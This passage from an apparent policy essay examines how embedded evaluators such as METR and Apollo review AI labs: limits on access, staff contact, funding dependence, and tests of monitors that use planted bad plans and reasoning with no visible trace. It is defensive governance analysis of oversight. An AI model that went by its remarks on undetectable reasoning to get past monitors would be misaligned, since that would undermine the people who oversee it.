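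Case C exposes a gap in METR's otherwise generous terms. Reuters lists architecture among the things METR doesn't see, although an earlier press account listed it among the details METR might have to leave out of its reports. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* attributes the restriction to Anthropic's fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

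METR's team might therefore not learn of the new design in its first week. They would have to suspect it from its effects, such as shorter traces or good answers with no visible reasoning, and then ask about it. Apollo may do better with case C at OpenAI, because one of its four questions is whether people could detect the relevant reasoning.

### Can staff speak to the reviewers?

An embedded team of six can't check everything, so it depends on employees to tell it where to look. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic. At OpenAI, if an employee without advance approval from the company approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. An engineer without that approval couldn't tell the reviewers about a missing model until OpenAI was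 involved.

Such an engineer could still go to the authorities, but SB 53 might not protect them, because it covers staff who report dangers or violations of the law, and a faster pace of research may be neither. Legislators could close this gap by also protecting staff who correct a company's false or incomplete answer to an official reviewer. The employee would then have to prove only that the company had left the hidden model out of its answer, not that the model was dangerous.

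Lack of time limits reviewers as much as lack of permission does. When two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt investigated OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face, they spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If that remains normal, evaluators will have to rely on AI help to decide whether AI systems are changing.

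### What academics gain

Academics can learn conclusions from these arrangements, which can be enough to change their plans. For example, a group that hears the pace has doubled can drop a four-year project that assumed the old pace.

Outsiders gain less certainty than the reviewers have. Suppose an academic thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's pace has doubled, and that a reviewer would report a doubling in 80% of the cases where it had happened and in 20% of those where it hadn't. After such a report, the academic should put the chance at about 63%. If a second, equally good reviewer agreed after working from separate evidence, the chance would rise to about 87%. But if the second reviewer had relied on the same spreadsheet from the same two employees, it might barely rise. A second team that chooses its own data is therefore more useful to outsiders than a longer report from the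 first.

Academics who see only the reviewers' conclusions also can't test their own monitoring methods on the hidden model or find mistakes in the reviewers' analysis. Embedded teams could partly solve this by running experiments for them. For example, a university group could send the code for a new monitor, and the team would run it on an unreleased model's traces and return one figure, such as the share of planted bad plans it caught. The company could check that the code didn't leak secrets. The academics would learn whether their method works on a frontier model, but if it failed, they might not learn why without seeing the traces.

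Such a service would have a long queue, and a company might reject tests that could embarrass it. The embedded team could at least publish how many requests the company refused.

### Dependence on goodwill

Almost everything above depends on companies continuing to invite reviewers. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but companies supply the access and free tokens. METR lists 22 reviews and evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 19 as partnerships. The three with no company involvement were all of DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR could not have produced an equivalent review of an unreleased American model without the developer's consent.

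A reviewer in that position has a reason to soften its criticism. So far METR has not obviously done so. It criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, and Anthropic gave it access for eleven weeks in August and employee-level access in October. But outsiders see only the reviewers that companies kept, and can't know which others the companies decided not to invite.

Payment makes the problem worse. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms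 so that a company can't shop for a lenient reviewer.

A government could remove the need for an invitation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's call for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas, including automated research that could speed up the other risks. A public agency could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Testers with government backing could keep working after an unwelcome report. They would help with case B only if the law let them see the research itself, since testing one finished model can't measure the pace of a company's research.

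Companies could adopt an easier remedy now by agreeing on the questions before anyone knows the answers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that reviewers test a developer's safety claims and publish the results. The same design would work for discontinuities. Every quarter, a reviewer would report how far the best internal model was ahead of the best public one, how fast the company was improving compared with a fixed earlier period, and whether any model could reason at length without readable text.

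The form of the answers would matter as much as the questions. Anthropic's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 in August, so a reviewer who was asked whether the pace had doubled would have had to say no. If the permitted answers had been "below 1.25", "1.25 to 1.75" and "above 1.75", the reviewer would have chosen the highest. A rival could learn almost nothing useful from ranges this wide, and the company could not choose a flattering threshold afterwards.

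The reviewer would also need the right to publish the answer without approval, and to say "could not determine" and give the reason. Apollo has negotiated part of this at OpenAI, where it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. METR may publicly question Anthropic's redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. A company could still hide its best model from a reviewer, but it would have to give a false answer to a direct question, and every employee who had used the model would know the answer was false.
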